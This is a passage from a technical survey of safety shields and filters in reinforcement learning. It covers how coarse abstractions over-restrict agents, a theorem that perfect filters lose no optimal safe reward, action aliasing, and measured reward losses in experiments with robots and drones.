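If a shield is too cautious, the designer can use it for training and then remove it. Carr and colleagues trained agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes and then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks, with at most one violation per episode:

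| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

After the sudden switch-off, the agents violated the specification in 47 per cent of the remaining 4,000 episodes, not far below the 63 per cent for agents that had never had a shield. They had learned good routes but had no experience of the actions the shield used to block. During the gradual switch-off, the shield still blocked most forbidden actions, but the agents occasionally carried one out and were penalised.

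Removing the shield lets the agent take every action that was wrongly blocked, but it also removes the safety guarantee. Carr and colleagues recommend this when a violation is unfortunate but not critical. It can also make the trained network easier to verify, since the analysis no longer has to include the shield.

### A passage cut into cells

Position, speed and temperature vary continuously, so a finite model has to divide them into cells. For example, suppose a robot, treated as a point, is driving along a passage between walls at x = 0.5 and x = 3.5 metres. With cells 1 metre wide, starting at 0, the walls touch the first and fourth cells, and the two cells between them are free. With cells 2 metres wide, one wall touches the cell from 0 to 2 and the other touches the cell from 2 to 4, so the whole 3-metre passage is blocked in the model.

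Accounting for motion makes the shield forbid even more safe actions. Suppose that at each step the robot steers half a metre left, half a metre right, or straight ahead, and can drift up to 0.2 metres to either side. Going straight is actually safe from any position between 0.7 and 3.3 metres.

| Cell width | Free cells | Width they cover | Width where the shield allows "straight" |
|---|---|---|---|
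| 2 m | 0 | 0 m | 0 m |
| 1 m | 2 | 2 m | 0 m |
| 0.5 m | 5 | 2.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 0.25 m | 11 | 2.75 m | 2.25 m |
| Real passage | – | 3 m | 2.6 m |

With 1-metre cells, a robot in the cell from 1 to 2 might be at x = 1 and drift to 0.8, which is in a cell with a wall. The shield therefore blocks "straight" in the cell from 1 to 2, and in the other free cell for the same reason. The robot has to zigzag down a passage it could have driven straight through.

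Shifting the grid takes less computation than refining it, but it isn't enough in this example. If the 2-metre cells start at x = 1 instead of 0, the cell from 1 to 3 is free. However, no steering action is certain to keep the robot inside that cell, so the backward computation still marks it as losing. Smaller cells always help eventually, but halving the cell width in d dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵈ, which is 64 for a system with six variables.

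### Finer grids and better-aligned grids

The 2023 experiments of Brorholt and colleagues show how abruptly a grid can fail. To find out where a cell leads, their program simulates the system from a few evenly spaced points inside it. On three systems, a coarse grid gave no usable shield because the program judged the starting state unsafe:

| System | Cells in failed grid | Cells in working grid | Time for working grid |
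|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 190,000 | 1.5 million | 13 to 36 minutes |
| Oil pump | 280,000 | 1.1 million | 32 minutes to 5 hours 23 minutes |
| Voltage converter | 310,000 | 1.7 million | 4 to 18 minutes |

The times depend on the number of simulated points. For the converter, the coarse grid produced a shield when two points per dimension were simulated, but not with three or four. Using only two points missed some transitions, which made the game look easier than it was. Tests of that shield found no violations, so including the missed transitions might have reduced permissiveness without improving safety.

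This kind of sampling cannot guarantee safety absolutely. Brorholt and colleagues instead report 99 per cent confidence that a run is safe with a probability of at least 99.9995 per cent. For the bouncing ball, they also tried a rigorous method that overestimates which states can be reached from each cell. It needed a grid of 3.6 million cells and took 41 hours, while sampling took 19 minutes on the same grid. With a coarser time step, the rigorous method ran for more than 24 hours and then classified the starting state as unsafe.

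A grid can also fail because its lines run across the system's motion. In the 2024 work of Brorholt and colleagues, a point circles an obstacle at a constant distance and never touches it. On a coarse square grid, however, every cell ends up marked unsafe, because each contains some point whose orbit enters a cell already marked unsafe. Dividing the grid by angle and radius instead of x and y removes the problem, because the orbits then run parallel to the grid lines.

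They then let an agent steer a satellite on such orbits past several obstacles, with a reward for each destination it visited:

| Shield | Cells | Computing time | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.123 |
| Grid over x and y | 176,400 | 161 seconds | 0.786 |
| Grid over angle and radius | 27,300 | 10 seconds | 1.499 |

With the square grid, the shield closed off a large area around the central obstacle, and the agent earned 30 per cent less than without a shield. With the other grid, it earned 33 per cent more. The specification was the same in both cases, so the loss came from the abstraction. A good change of coordinates takes almost no computation, but Brorholt and colleagues don't yet have a general procedure for finding one. For the satellite and the ball, they used physical quantities that stay constant during free motion. For a pole balancing on a cart, they knew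 of no such quantity, so they fitted a curve to the result of a short, rough computation.

A shield can also forbid safe actions because its grid covers only a limited range of states. A fast ball may leave the grid, and *Uppaal Coshy* lets the user declare all states outside it safe or unsafe. If they are declared unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already fast, even though such a ball is in no danger of coming to rest. Declaring them safe makes the shield more permissive, but the computation does not check that they are in fact safe.

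### Agents that cannot communicate

When several agents share a space, a central shield can approve their actions jointly. Suppose two robots stand on either side of an empty cell, and each can enter it or wait. Only entering together is unsafe, so the central shield allows three of the four combinations. Without communication, each robot needs its own list of allowed actions, and every combination of actions from the two lists has to be safe. One robot may then have both options while the other must wait, which leaves two combinations. Swapping the robots' lists also leaves two, so no single pair of lists is the most permissive.

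*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis) gives an algorithm that splits a central shield in this way. For each state of the shield, the algorithm starts with one safe joint action. It then goes through the agents' remaining actions and adds each one if all the new joint actions it allows are safe.

The second condition is that each local shield must be able to update its state without knowing what the other agents did. In Melcer and colleagues' example, several agents operate valves and can see only the flow of water. If no water comes out of another agent's valve, that valve may be closed, or open but dry by chance. If the central shield moves to different states in these two cases, a local shield can't tell which state to move to, so the algorithm also rejects actions that would create this ambiguity.

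If the central shield already meets both conditions, the split shield is maximally permissive. Otherwise the result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the actions, and the only guarantee is that at least one joint action remains in every state.

The loss was small in the experiments. Two robots, each with five actions, had to swap places on a grid without colliding. Of the 25 joint actions, the central shield allowed 23.30 on average and the split shield 22.07, which is 5 per cent fewer. In a second task, where the agents had momentum, the central shield allowed 21.67 on average and the split shield 20.81. These averages weight all states of the shield equally. The restrictions apply mainly when the agents are close together, so agents that often meet lose more actions.

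Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of shield consistently earned more reward. The split shield earned less on two of the four maps with random starting positions (80.3 against 88.4 and 73.1 against 78.1, with standard errors of at most 3.5). It earned more in the momentum task with hidden velocities (80.5 against 70.8).

Computing the central shield took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. The central shield is the bottleneck because its size tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents. Melcer and colleagues also report that they wrote several versions of the model with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had an accurate one.

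### Loosening the shield as the model improves

An adaptive shield starts with a rough model and refines it with data from operation. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) describes an early version that updates its model at fixed intervals and computes a new shield each time. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the model contains unknown parameters with loose bounds, so the shield is very cautious at first. Measurements tighten the bounds, but each tightening uses up part of a safety budget, and once the budget is gone the bounds can't be tightened further. An agent that uses the budget on unimportant parameters is left with an over-restrictive shield, so the method lets the agent learn when to use it.

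A cautious shield can make data hard to collect, because it blocks the actions that would show it to be too cautious. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for agents that know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The paper's program estimates a range for each probability. If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a robust shield uses the 30 per cent estimate and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10 per cent estimate and allows it.

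Hoeffding's inequality gives a rough estimate of how many trials it takes to unblock such an action. With confidence 1 − δ, n trials determine a probability to within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). If the true risk is 10 per cent, the agent needs about 265 trials to be 99 per cent confident that the risk is below 20 per cent, and about 26 of those trials will end in a violation.

Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield in 5 per cent of its steps and pick any action at random. When they confined this exploration to allowed actions, the agent stopped looking for other routes once the shield had allowed one, and in two of five test environments it missed better ones. Ignoring the shield weakens the safety guarantee, since an unshielded step can end in a violation. A robust shield can also lead to a less safe policy. In an aircraft task, the agent soon collected plenty of data on the first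 passable route, which made that route look safer than the others. The shield then kept the agent on it, although safer routes may have existed.

The timing of updates matters too, but not in a consistent way. Each cell of this table gives the final reward and the share of unsafe episodes:

| Episodes between updates | Passing a predator | Avoiding sinkholes | Flying near a gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
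| 250 | −10.74 (9.7%) | 78.71 (5.4%) | −2.32 (0.0%) |
| 1,000 | 5.27 (4.5%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 8.27 (3.9%) |
| 2,000 | 6.06 (4.0%) | 57.93 (3.6%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

For comparison, Brorholt and colleagues also computed shields from the true probabilities. Near the gravity well, the agent with such a shield received a reward of 19.86 and was unsafe in 4.5 per cent of episodes. With the adaptive shield updated every 1,000 episodes, the agent was unsafe about as often but received less than half the reward.

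## When shielding costs no reward

A shielded agent can earn less than an unrestricted one because the specification rules out the best behaviour, because the shield also blocks safe behaviour, or because the agent makes poor use of what the shield allows. Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes. One would earn 10 but crosses a closed yard, which the specification forbids. The other two are safe and earn 8 and 5. Because the shield uses a coarse model, it allows only the route worth 5. The robot keeps proposing the yard, and each time the shield makes it wait, which earns 0.

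| Part of the loss | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the specification | Best unrestricted value minus best safe value | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Over-restriction | Best safe value minus best value the shield allows | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| Poor adaptation | Best value the shield allows minus what the agent achieves | 5 − 0 = 5 |

The parts add up to the difference of 10, and none of them can be negative if the shield is correct. Only a weaker specification reduces the loss caused by the specification itself. A more precise model reduces over-restriction, and better training reduces poor adaptation.

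Comparing a shielded agent with an unshielded one doesn't measure these parts directly, because the unshielded agent may itself fall far short of the best unrestricted value. This is how the shielded agents in Pac-Man could score higher than the unshielded ones.

### Convergence with a shield in place

Alshiekh and colleagues show that learning algorithms can still converge when a shield is used. They treat the shield and the environment together as a new Markov decision process, in which each state pairs a state of the environment with a state of the shield. Pre-shielding removes actions from this process, while post-shielding gives each unsafe action the effect and reward of its replacement. An algorithm that converges on every standard Markov decision process therefore converges on this one too.

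The argument holds only if the shield chooses replacement actions by a fixed rule. The rule can be random and can depend on the current state and the agent's proposal, but its probabilities must not change over time. Suppose that when the agent proposes the forbidden route, the shield tosses a fair coin to choose between the route worth 5 and waiting, which is worth 0. Proposing the forbidden route then has an average value of 2.5, which the agent can learn. If an operator kept changing the odds, the average would keep changing too, and the agent's estimate might never settle.

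The agent must also observe the shield's state, unless the current observation alone determines which actions are safe. In the water tank, a valve setting has to last three seconds, so at level 50 the shield sometimes lets the agent close the valve and sometimes doesn't. An agent that observes only the level can't tell whether it may close the valve.

This argument applies only to reward lost through poor adaptation. The delivery robot would learn to propose the route worth 5, but it would still lose 3 points to over-restriction.

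### The perfect-filter theorem

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2026) that over-restriction can also vanish. They use "safety filter", a common term in control engineering, for a component that replaces unsafe actions as a post-shield does. They reserve "shield" for components computed from a finite abstraction, whereas their filter works on the original states, which may be continuous.

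The theorem compares two decision processes. The safety-critical process is a Markov decision process with a set of failure states. The agent must maximise its expected discounted return while keeping the probability of ever entering a failure state at zero. In the filtered process, the agent faces no constraint and may propose any action. When it proposes action a in state s, the filter executes the action φ(s, a), and the reward and next state depend on that executed action.

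Let Ω be the largest set of non-failure states in which some policy can keep the agent forever. Ω corresponds to the winning region of a safety game. An action is safe in a state of Ω if all its possible outcomes lie in Ω. A perfect filter replaces unsafe actions with safe ones and leaves safe actions unchanged, so it is a maximally permissive post-shield when the model is exact.

If a perfect filter exists, training starts in Ω, rewards are bounded, and neither the environment nor the filter changes over time, then

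1. the agent stays in Ω throughout training, whatever it proposes;
2. an algorithm that converges on such decision processes in general also converges on the filtered one;
3. a policy within ε of the best value in the filtered process, used with the same filter, is safe and within ε of the best value in the safety-critical process.

The extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) contains the full proof. The proof of the last claim first shows that the safe policies are exactly those that choose only safe actions. If some policy could avoid failure with probability 1 from a state outside Ω, then Ω could be enlarged by adding every state from which that policy succeeds, which contradicts Ω being the largest such set. So any action that might lead out of Ω carries some probability of failure, whatever the agent does afterwards.

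Next, the proof compares the best values. In the safety-critical process, the best value V satisfies

V(s) = the maximum of r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] over all safe actions a,

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and E[V(s′)] the expected value of the next state. In the filtered process, the maximum runs over all proposals, with φ(s, a) in place of a. But the actions φ(s, a) are exactly the safe actions, since the filter executes only safe actions and each safe action gets through when the agent proposes it. The two equations are therefore the same. Because γ is below 1, they have only one solution, so the best values are equal. Finally, a policy earns the same in the filtered process as its executed actions earn in the safety-critical one, so a gap of at most ε in one is a gap of at most ε in the other.

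With a perfect filter, the delivery robot can propose the route worth 8 and take it. If it proposes the yard, it ends up taking a safe action worth at most 8. Over-restriction loses no reward, and the loss from poor adaptation approaches zero as training approaches the optimum. The specification still lowers the best achievable reward by 2.

Oh and colleagues call the separation of safety and performance complete, but they measure performance against the best safe policy. Their theorem does not limit how much reward is lost by imposing the safety specification itself, which can be all of it. For the drone whose motor might fail at any step, a perfect filter prevents takeoff but loses no reward by this measure, because the best safe policy also stays on the ground.

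The proof also holds whichever safe action replaces an unsafe one, so the replacement rule doesn't affect the best value, although it may affect how fast the agent learns.

### Two driving tasks

Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods. In the Goal task, a small two-wheeled car had to reach a fixed point among four pillars. In the Circle task, it had to drive along a circle as fast as possible. A square wall surrounded the area in both tasks, and crossing it or hitting a pillar was a violation.

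They couldn't compute a perfect filter. The car's observations have 72 dimensions in Goal and 40 in Circle, and the exact method handles at most six continuous dimensions. They instead trained neural networks for 2 million steps to estimate how safe each state is and to provide a fallback policy that tries to avoid violations. From these networks they built two filters:

- The value-based filter relies on the safety estimate and switches to the fallback when the estimate is too low.
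- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback. It allows the action only if the car practically comes to a stop without a violation. A stopped car stays safe, so this filter gives a real guarantee.

Oh and colleagues trained the filtered agent with soft actor-critic (SAC). They compared it with SAC without a filter, where each episode ended at the first violation, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which keeps expected violations within a set limit. They ran each method five times, for 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

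| Method | Violations during training | Return in Goal | Return in Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | None | About equal to SAC alone | Highest |
| SAC, value-based filter | Fewer than either method without a filter | About equal to SAC alone | About equal to SAC alone |
| SAC alone | Most in Circle | – | – |
| CPO | Most in Goal | Much lower | Close to none |

With more training, CPO caught up with SAC alone in both tasks. The Circle task rewards moving fast near a wall, so exploring without a filter leads to many crashes. Oh and colleagues suggest that the rollout-based filter helped by preventing these crashes and leaving more useful experience. In the Goal task, the direct path is often safe, and the filter made less difference to learning speed.

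These results fit the theorem, but they don't test its central claim, because the best safe value of either task is unknown. In Circle, the car with the rollout-based filter never violated the rules and still earned more reward than the others, so the other methods must have fallen short of the best safe value. The tests also don't measure how much obeying the specification reduces reward, because the car without a filter lost all further reward at its first violation and so had a strong incentive to obey the rules too.

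The count of zero violations covers only the driving policy's training. Learning the filter took 13 to 20 times as many simulated steps, but one filter can serve many tasks if the environment and failure states stay the same.

### When the safe set is inexact

If the filter's safe set is too large, the safety guarantee fails, and if it is too small, the filter blocks safe actions. How much this reduces the reward depends on which safe actions are blocked, not on how many. The filter may block a thousand detours without reducing the reward at all, but if it blocks the only doorway to the goal, the agent loses the whole reward.

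For a single task, a filter sacrifices no reward to over-restriction if it blocks every unsafe action and allows the actions of one best safe policy. But the best policy depends on the reward. If a filter never executes some safe action in some state, the agent can't earn a reward given only for that action in that state. To preserve the best safe performance under every possible reward, a filter must therefore keep every safe action available. This is the main practical reason to want maximal permissiveness when the task isn't known in advance.

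Learned filters have no such guarantee. *FAITH* (2026) gives a similar equivalence result for perfect filters but states that it is "not a guarantee for the deployed controller", because the learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

Over-restriction can also ease as more data is collected. In the experiments in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the return under robust shields recovered as the number of samples grew, while shields that relied on a single estimate of each probability could violate the safety requirement.

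### Unsafe starts and changing environments

Outside the largest safe set, every policy has some probability of failure, so no best safe value exists there, and the filter may have no safe action left. A designer can avoid such starting states in a simulator, but not when someone switches on a robot in a bad position. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) draw a random starting state, check whether their filter can find a safe plan from it, and draw again if it can't. For a simulated drone, this made learning converge faster and, combined with filtering the drone's actions, reduced violations during training almost to zero.

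The theorem also requires the environment to stay the same. If a robot's brakes wear out, a safe set computed for new brakes is too large, and the robot may crash. If someone fits better brakes, the old set is too small, and the filter blocks speeds that are now safe. An adaptive shield also breaks the assumption, because the same proposed action can have different effects before and after an update. The convergence argument then applies only after the last update.

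The case is harder when other agents learn or change their tactics. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study a game in which two four-legged robots each try to be the first to reach the other's end line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. A policy that is optimal against one opponent may do badly against another, so the single-agent theorem doesn't directly apply.

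In a two-robot game, Wu and colleagues count an action as safe only if it keeps the robot safe whatever its opponent does. An equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither robot can gain by changing its own policy alone. If both robots have perfect filters, every equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game restricted to safe policies, because a perfect filter leaves safe actions unchanged. If a robot could gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game, it could propose the same actions in the filtered game and gain there too. The result doesn't cover an opponent that risks a fall for a faster run.

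### Training that gets stuck

The convergence claim holds only if the filtered process still meets the learning algorithm's own conditions, such as enough exploration by the agent. A filter can also make learning harder. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Suppose a robot near a shelf may drive at no more than 1 metre a second and would earn the most reward at 0.5. If its policy proposes 3, the filter reduces the speed to 1. It does the same for 2.9 or 3.1, so small changes give the algorithm no sign that a lower speed would be better. The robot may keep driving at 1 even though the filter would allow 0.5.

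Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. They prove that the best value is the same whether the designer treats the filter as part of the environment, as in the theorem, or as part of the policy, but training can differ. If the filter is part of the environment, many algorithms estimate the value of each proposal with a second network, called the critic. A perfect critic would give 2.9 and 3.1 the same value, but a real critic's errors may still produce a slope that helps the policy escape. If the filter is part of the policy, the algorithm computes gradients through the filter, and this always removes the gradient component that points across the safety limit.

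They compared both designs on four control tasks using TD3, an algorithm that learns deterministic policies. Training had convergence problems on three of the tasks when the filter was in the policy, but on none when it was in the environment.

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the square of the correction. Proposing 2.9 then scores better than proposing 3.1, and the policy moves down towards the safe range. Under a perfect filter, the penalty leaves the best value unchanged, because the best safe policy can propose its actions directly and is never penalized. A policy that adds random noise to its actions may still be penalized whenever it operates close to the limit. This may explain why the penalty slightly lowered the return of A2C, which uses stochastic policies, on a navigation task where the best safe route runs close to obstacles. The penalty raised A2C's return on the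 other three tasks.

### Adding or removing the filter after training

Designers often add a filter to a policy that is already trained, a case the theorem doesn't cover. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows how this can lose reward in Q-learning, where the agent learns a value for each action and takes the one with the highest value. If that action is unsafe and the filter replaces it with the closest safe action, the replacement may not be the best safe one. The delivery robot's route worth 5 might run beside the yard, while the route worth 8 starts on the other side of the building. The remedy is to take the highest-valued safe action, using values calculated on the assumption that later actions will also be safe.

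*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) gives a general bound on the cost of adding a filter. Suppose the filter changes the policy's action probabilities by at most δ in every state, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The return then falls by at most

√2 · γ · A · √δ / (1 − γ)²,

where A is the largest difference between the value of a single action and the policy's average value in the same state. If a filter removes an action that the policy takes 1 per cent of the time and scales up the others, δ is about 0.01. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, the bound permits a loss of about 1,400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100, so in this case the bound rules nothing out.

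Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight, with a maximum return of 250. The permitted area was 5 per cent smaller than the figure, so a perfect flight would have broken the rules. Drones that trained with the filter also had safe starting states and a penalty on corrections:

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
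|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for each violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty with weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty with weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |

Adding the filter to the policy in the first row lowered its return by 21.9 points. Training with the filter recovered 13.9 of those points, so at least that much of the loss came from the policy being poorly adapted to the filter. The other 8 points may have been lost because the specification itself rules out some reward, because the filter blocks more than the specification requires, or because the policy still hadn't fully adapted. These figures are rough, because returns with the filter varied by about 14 to 17 points across training runs and starting positions. Training with a simple penalty for violations instead of the filter recovered 10.1 points, so most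 of the recovery didn't depend on having the filter in training.

Part of the loss came from chattering, in which the policy repeatedly pushes against a limit and the filter pushes back. The motor commands of the drone trained without a filter or penalty changed more than twice as fast as those of the drone in the third row. The loss was larger on a real drone, where the maximum return was 375. A policy trained without the filter earned 263.5 when used with it, while one trained with the filter earned 316.1. A policy trained without the filter but with a penalty for violations earned 311.7, so here too the penalty made up most of the difference.

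Removing the filter can reduce the return far more than adding it does. The simulated drone in the third row relied on the filter's corrections, and its return fell from 214.1 to 31.2 without them. With the larger correction penalty, removing the filter did not change the return, but the drone still violated the constraints.

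## Measured losses in reward and task completion

The theorems on reward concern the best policy a shield allows, but a learning agent may never find that policy. Experiments measure how well an agent does after limited training. In most of them, the shielded agent earned at least as much reward as the unshielded one. When it earned less, the shield usually blocked too much, or the agent hadn't adapted to being corrected.

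### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points per package and loses 50 for a crash. Without a shield, it delivers in 90 of 100 runs and crashes in the other 10, for an average return of 4 points. With a shield, it delivers in 70 runs and runs out of time in 30, for an average of 7. The shield raises the return but reduces the number of completed deliveries. If the robot lost only 10 points for a crash, it would average 8 without the shield, and the shield would seem to lower the return as well.

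A study should report return, completed tasks and violations separately, and leave penalties for violations out of the final score. In their 2023 experiments, Brorholt and colleagues applied such penalties only during training. They repeated each experiment ten times and tested every trained agent on 1,000 runs.

The intervention rate is also worth reporting, but it depends heavily on the agent. In one drone model from *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, the risk of a violation without a shield was 1.4 per cent for a timid agent and 24 per cent for a greedy one. The same shield has far more to correct with the greedy agent, so the paper gives the share of allowed actions for several agents.

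The right baseline for measuring a shield's losses is the best safe policy. A program can compute this policy for small models, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots the optimal policy's performance next to that of the learned ones. If the shield relies on a learned model, comparing it with a shield computed from the true model, as in Brorholt and colleagues (2026), shows how much of the loss comes from errors in the learned model.

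Both agents also need the same training budget, and the result can depend on whether the budget counts steps or hours. In the drone simulation of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, agents that trained with a safety filter and safe starting states needed only 40 per cent as many steps as ordinary training to pass a return of 200. But with the correction penalty added, each step took five times as long, so at that speed the filtered agent would need about twice as much computing time. In a more detailed and slower simulator, a filtered step took only 14 per cent longer. Which method is faster therefore depends on how long the simulator or robot takes to run each step.

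### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings. The first consisted of two grid worlds in which a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. The robot earned a reward for completing the round and a penalty for breaking a safety rule. On the 9-by-9 grid, it had to avoid crashes and could not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. On the 15-by-9 grid, it had to avoid the walls and an opponent that circled the centre. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the 9-by-9 grid and 0.6 seconds for the 15-by-9 grid.

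Only the unshielded agents ever had negative rewards, and the shielded agents tended to learn faster. Part of this advantage came from extra learning updates. Whenever the shield rejected a proposal, the agent updated its estimates for at least two actions, and for up to four if it had submitted a ranking of three. Unshielded agents didn't get these updates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blocking unsafe actions.

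On the 15-by-9 grid, only the agent whose shield accepted three ranked actions and didn't penalize rejected ones found the optimal path. Agents that submitted a single action or received penalties settled on a longer path. The abstraction was precise and all the shields enforced the same rule, so the optimal path was open to every shielded agent, and the others lost reward because of how they learned.

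On the 9-by-9 grid, Alshiekh and colleagues also trained an agent with large penalties for unsafe actions instead of a shield. That agent never reached the maximum reward. An agent with neither a shield nor large penalties did reach it, as did an agent whose shield received three ranked actions and penalised corrections.

The other three settings gave these results:

| Setting | What the shield enforced | Effect on reward | Effect on safety |
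|---|---|---|---|
| Car driving clockwise round a block | No crashes into walls | Faster learning | No crashes; the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
| Submarine in the Atari game Seaquest | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not early without a rescued diver | No change | No violations |
| Water tank | Limits on level and valve switching | Same optimal policy, reached much sooner | No violations |

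The water-tank result held for two learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, even though energy use had several local minima where an agent could get stuck. In Seaquest, the two rules covered only when to surface, so the agent still had to learn on its own to fight and pick up divers.

These experiments are good evidence that a shield doesn't have to reduce reward. They are weaker evidence of how large the benefit is, because Alshiekh and colleagues don't state how many runs they averaged or how much the runs varied. The rewards in the grid worlds and the driving task also include penalties for violations, which a shielded agent avoids automatically.

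### Learning with an opponent

Könighofer and colleagues ran an experiment with a delivery drone and a hostile second drone. The agent receives a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for each violation and a small penalty for each step. It learns with proximal policy optimisation at default settings, with or without a pre-shield. The results are averages over five runs of about 120,000 steps.

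The shielded agent never crashed and learned much faster than the unshielded agent, which eventually reached a similar reward after many collisions. Könighofer and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the shield handling the hard part of the task, which is avoiding the second drone. They publish averaged curves but do not report the spread.

Pranger and Könighofer report a larger difference in a similar test. Their agent had to reach a goal while an adversary chased it, again with five runs per setting. The shielded agent quickly learned the task. The unshielded agent never learned to escape, and its reward stayed low until training ended. Its reward might have caught up with more training, as the unshielded delivery drone's did. If an experiment stops early, a shield that only speeds up learning can therefore appear to raise the achievable reward.

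In a second test, the agent could slip on a floor next to lava. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training, so a good reward does not prove that an agent behaves safely.

A shield can also help when an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and can't explore. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, shielded methods did better than unshielded ones when data were scarce, both on average and in the worst 1 per cent of outcomes. With large datasets, the two tended to reach similar results. The shield did not prevent the methods from finding near-optimal policies.

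### Filters that pick the closest safe action

Markgraf and colleagues also measured how much action aliasing reduces performance when the filter is part of the environment and when it is part of the policy. Aliasing occurs when a filter that picks the closest safe action turns many different proposed actions into the same one, which weakens the learning signal.

How much of the signal is lost depends on the shape of the safe set. Suppose a drone has two motors with thrusts u₁ and u₂, and safety requires u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2. The filter maps the proposals (2, 2) and (3, 3) to the same safe action, (1, 1). If the best action is (0.5, 0.5), the drone should reduce both thrusts, but going from (3, 3) to (2, 2) makes no difference to what it does. A small change (d₁, d₂) in an unsafe proposal changes the executed action by

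((d₁ − d₂)/2, (d₂ − d₁)/2),

which is zero whenever both thrusts change by the same amount. The algorithm can still learn how to divide the thrust between the motors, but it gets no signal about the total. At a corner of the safe set, even that may disappear. If each thrust has its own limit of 1, every proposal above both limits becomes (1, 1), and no small change has any effect.

This loss affects every update when the filter is inside the policy, but errors in the critic can reduce it when the filter is in the environment. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two designs produce identical updates for algorithms such as A2C, which sample actions from a stochastic policy and estimate only the values of states.

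TD3's returns on the four test tasks show the size of the difference. Each figure is the mean and standard deviation over seven training runs, each tested from ten random seeds. Returns closer to zero are better. The remedies penalise the distance between the proposed and executed actions, and the table shows the best remedy and weight for each task.

| Task | Filter in environment | With best penalty | Filter in policy | With best remedy |
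|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 ± 7.2 | −13.2 ± 8.2 | −10.5 ± 7.4 | −7.5 ± 5.7 |
| Stabilising a quadrotor | −49.4 ± 6.8 | −42.8 ± 11.8 | −66.3 ± 16.8 | −44.3 ± 10.3 |
| Navigating among obstacles | −34.2 ± 20.1 | −32.7 ± 20.7 | −51.3 ± 23.0 | −26.1 ± 18.2 |
| Managing a building's energy | −16.1 ± 8.8 | −18.7 ± 8.8 | −26.5 ± 19.3 | −12.6 ± 5.1 |

The best achievable return is the same in both designs, so the differences come from learning. Without a remedy, the filter inside the policy did clearly worse on the three tasks where training had convergence problems. Adding a remedy let it match or beat the other design. But differentiating through the filter made training take 3.6 to 12 times as long. Also, the last column shows the best of eight settings, while the penalty column shows the best of only four.

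Which remedy worked better depended on where the best safe action lies in the safe set. One adds the square of the shield's correction to the policy's loss at each step. This can move a proposed action to the edge of the safe set but no further, and it worked best for navigation, where the shortest route runs close to obstacles. The other trains a second network to predict future corrections. It can move the policy's actions into the interior of the safe set, and it did better on the remaining tasks.

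The standard deviations are large, and how much they weaken a comparison depends on where the variation comes from. In the navigation task, the two designs without remedies differ by 17 points. The standard error of that difference would be about 4 points if all 70 tests per design were independent. If the variation came entirely from differences between the seven training runs, the standard error would be about 12 points, and the 17-point difference could easily be due to chance.

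### Fewer corrections do not always mean more reward

Markgraf and colleagues' results also show that a low intervention rate does not guarantee a good return. In the energy task, TD3 with the filter in the environment needed 17.2 corrections on average and returned −16.1. A penalty with weight 1 eliminated the corrections, but the return fell to −23.1 ± 12.0 because the agent learned to stay too far from the limits.

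In the navigation task, the penalty could increase the number of corrections. A2C needed 57 corrections without a penalty and 100 in every test with a penalty of weight 2. Its return fell from −19.5 ± 19.9 without the penalty to −56.1 ± 14.3 with it.

On the pendulum task, A2C without a remedy for poor adaptation had a return of −177.1 ± 31.3 and needed 170 corrections. When Markgraf and colleagues added the squared correction to the policy's training loss with weight 2, the return rose to −7.1 ± 6.4, with about 12 corrections. The task and filter were the same in both cases, so the first agent lost at least 170 points because of poor adaptation, not because of the specification or the filter.

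### Shields added only at deployment

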